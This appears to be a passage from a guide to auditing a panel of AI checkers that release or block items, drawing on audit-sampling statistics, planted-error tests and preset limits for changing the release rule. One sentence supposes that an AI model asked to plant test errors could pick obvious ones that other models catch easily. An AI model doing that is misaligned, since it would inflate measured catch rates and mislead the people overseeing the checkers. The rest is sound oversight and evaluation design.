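The number 60 fits a simple bound. If a share q of all items is faulty, a random sample of n contains no faulty item with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about e^(−nq) when q is small. This falls to 5% when nq is about 3. So after no failures in n items, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

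3/n

For 60 items, that is 5%. Halving the limit takes twice as many items. The bound assumes a random sample and a reviewer who recognises every fault. A larger sample does not reduce the chance of an unsuitable test or an overlooked misstatement, which the PCAOB calls *nonsampling risk*. A sampled item that nobody managed to review shouldn't be left out of the count. In a test of controls, the auditor ordinarily counts it as a failure.

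### A sampling plan for released items

If the team uses the mixed rule and has people read 20 released items a day, the review queue grows from 152 items to 172, and the average time until a decision rises only from 2.4 minutes to 2.7. Under the veto, the same sample would push the load to 361 items, which is above capacity. Reviewers would spend all their time on false alarms and have none left to look for missed errors.

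The mixed rule releases about 848 items a day, and these fall into two groups. About 190 drew one ordinary finding, and about 659 drew none. Most of the missed faults are in the much smaller group, so the team should sample the groups separately. With ten items a day from each, it has 300 from each group after 30 working days:

| Group | Released a day | Ordinary faults expected in 300 | Critical faults expected in 300 |
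|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary finding | 190 | 22 | 0.9 |
| No findings | 659 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

To estimate the number of missed faults a day, the team multiplies the rate in each sample by the size of its group and adds the results. Pooling the 600 items instead would give far too much weight to the items with a finding.

The first group tests the rule itself. Releasing these items is right as long as the faulty ones do less harm than blocking the sound ones would. This holds until about 12% of the group, or 36 of the 300, has an ordinary fault, assuming that an ordinary fault counts as 5 false alarms, a critical one counts as 100, and the share of critical faults is as expected. If the true rate of ordinary faults is also as expected, the sample would very rarely reach 36 by chance.

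The sample is too small for critical faults. Even if reviewers find none among the 300 items without findings, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which allows almost 7 missed critical faults a day, compared with an expected one every two days. Lowering the bound to one a day would take a sample of almost 2,000 items with no critical fault, and the team would probably find at least one in that many even if the panel was working as expected.

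### Planted errors

The team can measure the catch rate for critical faults by inserting a known one into each of some sound items and sending these through the panel with the rest. The checkers must not be able to tell which items were altered, and the release software must hold those items back even if they pass.

With 200 planted faults, the mixed rule should catch about 189. Finding 200 natural critical faults would take about 10,000 incoming items, all of which people would have to review in full. Planting faults takes much less review work because the team already knows where they are.

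Kim and colleagues explain why such tests can mislead. Inserted errors may differ from real ones in type and difficulty, so checkers may catch them at a different rate. An AI model asked to insert errors could, for instance, choose obvious ones that other models easily find. Raising the share of faulty items also makes the checkers' objections look more reliable than they are. In the running example, 29% of the veto's blocks are right. With the same checkers, 78% would be right on a test set where half the items contain a planted fault.

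The team should use planted errors to estimate the catch rate and real traffic to estimate how often a block is right. It can make the planted errors more realistic by copying errors found after release through sampling, user reports or incidents. If the panel catches 95% of the planted errors but misses most of those that turn up later, the planted ones are too easy.

Planted errors can also be used to measure how often reviewers release faulty items. The panel will block some of the planted items and send them to reviewers who don't know which items are tests. The share that reviewers wrongly release reflects both ordinary human error and the effect of fatigue, which the radiology study couldn't measure. Comparing this share on busy and quiet days would help separate the two.

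### Readings that should change the rule

The team should choose its limits before it sees the results, since otherwise it can explain away any number it doesn't like. For the mixed rule in the running example, reasonable limits after 30 working days would be:

| Reading | Expected | Limit | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of review capacity in use, including the sample | 49% | above 90% | Confirm findings before they block, or add reviewers |
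| Released items with one ordinary finding that have an ordinary fault | 22 of 300 | 36 or more | Block on one ordinary finding |
| Items blocked by a lone critical finding that have a critical fault | about 7% | below 1% | Require a second checker to confirm critical findings |
| Planted critical faults that the panel catches | 189 of 200 | fewer than 180 | Change the checkers or add a test |
| Planted critical faults that reviewers wrongly release | near zero | above 3% | Reduce false alarms |

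The 1% limit comes from the same comparison of harms as the 12% limit above. This reading is the most precise of the five because people review every blocked item, and over 30 days about 1,440 of those items will have a lone critical finding.

When the panel catches too few planted faults, lowering k helps only with those that a single checker reported as ordinary, not with those that no checker reported.

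If a reading is close to its limit, the team should take a larger sample before changing anything, since the PCAOB's view is that further work usually corrects a false suspicion. A reading well past the limit means that the assumptions behind the rule were wrong. In that case, the PCAOB requires auditors to revise their risk assessment and consider whether to change other tests that relied on it. The team should likewise reconsider every threshold it calculated from the old error rates.

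Changing the rule can itself overload the review queue. In the running example, blocking on one ordinary finding would raise the daily load from 152 items to 341. Reimann describes a way to introduce such a change gradually. When Cloudflare approves a new engineering standard, its AI reviewer at first reports violations without blocking anything. The standard's mandatory requirements can hold up a change only after a separate decision to enforce it. The reviewer had flagged nearly 230,000 violations, and almost 16,000 of them, or 7%, led it to withhold approval. Before a new voting rule takes effect, a team can similarly record for a few weeks which items the rule would have blocked and have people review a sample of them.
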